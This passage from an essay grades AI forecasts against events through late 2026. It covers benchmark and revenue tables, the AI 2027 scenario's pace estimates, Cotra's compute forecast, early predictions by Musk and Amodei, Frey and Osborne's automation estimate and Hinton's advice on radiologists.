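|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a human expert scores about 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
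| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Some respondents had better information than the starting values suggest, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and raised the FrontierMath score to 24%. The respondents' forecasts of AI's abilities were still good overall. They were less accurate about how people would respond to AI, predicting about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who gave later dates.

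Benjamin Todd argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, and in October 2026 he compared his own and other people's forecasts with events. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI researchers underestimated it too. As a LEAP panellist, he had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel did. The best score had reached 94% by September.

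The largest error was in mathematics. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed to have solved one of those problems, Navier–Stokes, though mathematicians may need years to validate the result. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, a newsletter from late November, reports that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, another of the problems, in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

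One bad input can cause an error of this kind. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which compared AI's computing needs with biology, was nearly right about spending and the price of chips. She assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, but the real figure was about 200%, according to the writer Scott Alexander, quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* on LessWrong. Over five years, algorithms become 3.7 times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%. Cotra took her figure mainly from progress on an old image-recognition task that had become easy, and she had said it was the input she trusted least.

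### The grading of *AI 2027*

In the *AI 2027* scenario, an AI company automates its coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario includes many numerical predictions with dates, so its authors could later compare them with events.

Many readers took the date in *AI 2027* for its authors' central forecast, but 2027 was closer to their mode, the single most likely year. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 12% in 2028 and 9% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 49% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, the median is 2029, and there is an 80% chance that AGI won't arrive in 2027. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers compared the old mode with a new median and wrongly reported the difference as a delay.

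The authors did move their dates later during 2025, though by less than those articles implied. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 when the scenario appeared to the end of 2030 by January 2026, and Eli Lifland's went from 2031 to 2035. Both had previously moved their medians much further in the other direction. Kokotajlo's was around 2070 in 2018, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021. Lifland moved his to 2050 the next year, after badly underestimating progress on MATH and MMLU, two of the tests that also surprised the tournament's forecasters.

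To grade the scenario, the group estimated a "pace" for each measure, where 1 means as fast as in the story and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading companies reach $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI had reached it by October, after six months. Counting only the months, that is a pace of about a third.

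AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario predicted. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about $20 billion instead of $18 billion. The best SWE-bench Verified score rose from 72% to only 74.5% by the middle of the year, while the scenario predicted 85%. That benchmark may have been a poor measure of progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI later audited 138 of its 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. That would make about a sixth of the whole benchmark faulty.

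The 65% figure depends on several choices. Seven of the 15 graded predictions concern computing power, which was mostly on pace, so the group averaged the category results instead of the individual predictions. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. METR's time horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of the group's model from April 2025, but at 0.66 times the pace of the graph the group published, which contained an error.

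The group scored worst on how much AI speeds up AI research. After METR found in a randomised trial that early-2025 tools had made experienced programmers slower, the group lowered its estimate of the speedup at the start of the story. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was then about the same as its original estimate for the start. One of the graders explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the low score mostly reflects this revision, not slow growth since.

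Much of the story's description proved more accurate than its numbers. It correctly predicted that AI assistants would be able to order a meal but have few regular users, and that coding agents would be changing programmers' work by the end of 2025. It overestimated how far ahead the leading company would be, putting the lead at three to nine months, while the group estimated the real lead at two months or less.

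By August 2026, the estimated pace had risen to 70–90%. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so the two grades aren't fully comparable. They say their biggest error was about public concern over AI, which had hardly grown in the survey they chose. The story also has China merging its AI projects by mid-2026, which apparently didn't happen, and the story's leading company is better protected against its own agents than real companies were.

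In August, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up AI research less than the story predicted. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. That estimate covers one company, and the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculate that METR's estimate puts AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the story, and they now expect fully automated AI research in 2027. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks automation by then is possible but less likely than not.

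Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on a 2021 forecast, his blog post "What 2026 Looks Like". Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly everything right. Two of the misses it lists were events that happened earlier than he predicted: the US restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, not mid-2024, and AI beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, not 2025. He also expected a wave of AI propaganda that didn't come. The article's author, Scott Alexander, helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge.

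### Forecasts that came too early

Some well-known people expected far more than AI delivered. In 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. The programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI, as he defined it, by the end of 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions* marks Taelin's and McLau's predictions as false and Musk's as mostly false.

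*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the small website AI Forecast Ledger, has settled five forecasts and counts one as a success. The four misses include Musk's claim, Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would soon be writing 90% of code. But the site's 20% success rate can't be compared with the record of a panel that answers whatever questions the organisers set, because the site collects the "loudest" predictions, and people tend to notice predictions that are extreme.

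The size of these errors also matters. Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. That is still short of 90% after 14 months, at a company with strong reasons to use Claude. McLau's date was wrong by less than a year if OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof holds. Todd suggests that readers would have done well to assume that what AI company leaders expected in six months would take six to 18 months.

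Predictions also varied widely on when AI would match the best human forecasters. Nate Silver thought it would take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. In July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* provisionally supported Cowen's prediction, though many of the test's questions were still open and the superforecasters' answers may need updating.

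### The 47% estimate

*The Future of Employment*, a 2013 paper by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford, estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. People often cite it as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. Read that way, it looks badly wrong, because US payroll employment grew from about 136 million that year to about 159 million in 2025.

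Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs computers would be capable of doing. They asked machine learning researchers to judge whether computers could do all the tasks in each of 70 occupations. They then trained a statistical model on those answers, using features such as how much dexterity, originality or persuasion each job needs, and applied it to 702 occupations. Their 47% figure is the share of workers in occupations that the model rated more than 70% likely to be automatable, "perhaps over the next decade or two". They said they were not estimating how many jobs would be lost, which would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance.

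Even as an estimate of what could be automated, the result depends on the method. Three years later, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn wrote a paper for the OECD that put the share of US jobs that could be automated at 9%. They used the tasks that individual workers reported doing, since people with the same job title do different work.

A fairer criticism of Frey and Osborne is that they expected the wrong kind of AI. They gave software developers and writers each about a 4% chance of being automatable, and drivers of heavy trucks 79%, because they thought creative work would take longest to automate. But AI could write code and prose before it could drive trucks on ordinary roads. Karger and colleagues note that Frey and Osborne's framework is still the standard baseline for classifying occupations by exposure to automation.

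### Hinton and the radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton tied a forecast about the need for radiologists to one about AI's capabilities. In 2016, he told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better than them within five years, though it might take ten. AI systems have since matched radiologists at finding particular diseases in particular kinds of scan, so he was partly right about capability. But hospitals kept hiring radiologists, and American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology in 2025, according to Deena Mousa's article in the magazine Works in Progress.

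Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent little more than a third of their time interpreting images. They also plan examinations, talk to patients and advise other doctors. Cheaper scan reading can lead doctors to order more scans. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. That defends his forecast but not his advice, since a student who followed it in 2016 would have missed a decade in which hospitals struggled to fill radiology posts.

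### Capability gains and measured effects

AI improved far more between 2023 and 2026 than most forecasters expected. How much of that improvement has reached the economy?

The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose gradually, from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and the economist Alex Tabarrok. The share would be near 50% by the end of 2030 if it kept gaining six points a year, or about 85% if it kept growing at the same proportional rate. Eight months is too short a period to show which pattern adoption is following. The share also doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI, so a firm that occasionally drafts an email with it counts the same as one that has rebuilt its operations.

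Large companies have expanded their use of AI agents without clearly earning more. In its August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, McKinsey found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. That figure doesn't measure the size of the effect, so those firms could have had larger gains than before. Competition could also lead companies to pass savings on to customers, who would benefit even if profits didn't rise.

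Software offers the closest view of where a gain can get lost. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). The earlier formula for tasks in fixed proportions gives a rough idea of the bottleneck. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as productive and releases rise by 30%, coding accounts for a share s of the work, where:

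1 / (s/2.8 + 1 − s) = 1.3, so s ≈ 0.36

On that reading, nearly two thirds of the work of releasing software consists of tasks that AI had not sped up, such as deciding what to build, testing it and approving its release. The missing downloads need a separate explanation. People want only so many new programs, and the extra ones may not be very good.

The evidence on young workers has become stronger, though economists still dispute the cause. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen originally found a 13% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI. The gap is 19% in their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*. Yet wages in exposed jobs rose in their original study, and they found little effect on older workers. Karger and colleagues cite Davis, who shows that wages in exposed sectors haven't fallen, and Gimbel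 and colleagues, who show that the overall mix of occupations is stable.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 7% of new recruits at the 15 largest technology companies have a year's experience or less, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Some of its panellists attribute the drop to AI and others to the wider economy, and the figures are consistent with both explanations.

Forecasters underestimated AI companies' revenue and the use of AI at work. For example, most of the LEAP panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but Todd puts the real figure at 5.7%. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large change in GDP or total employment by now. The forecasts that overestimated AI's effects, such as Hinton's, mostly inferred what would happen to an occupation directly from what AI could do.

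### Forecasts for 2030 and 2050

In the tournament, participants' accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk, so a good record on benchmarks doesn't show that a forecaster is right about 2050. The recent run of forecasts that proved too low is a reason to raise similar short-range forecasts of AI's abilities. It is a weaker reason to change forecasts for decades from now, which also depend on whether today's methods keep working.

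The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. We would learn much more about which group forecasts better if he does affirm it, because the experts gave that outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the result will be almost no evidence in the superforecasters' favor, since they gave that outcome 99% and the experts gave it 91%.

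Conditional forecasts are harder to check. When a panel decides in 2030 whether AI progress was slow, moderate or rapid, only the economists' growth forecast for the scenario it picks can be tested. If progress is moderate, their forecast of 3.3% growth under rapid progress will remain untested. The test of the chosen scenario's forecast will also be weak, because the forecasts for slow and rapid progress are 1.3 percentage points apart, and a recession or an oil shock could shift growth by that much over five years.

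There is little experience with forecasts that look decades ahead, and it shows that both bold predictions and skepticism can be wrong. In 1958, Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of the field, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer didn't beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. Someone who responded by discounting every bold claim about AI would have been right for decades, but would then have dismissed the prospect of an Olympiad gold medal three years before AI reached that standard.
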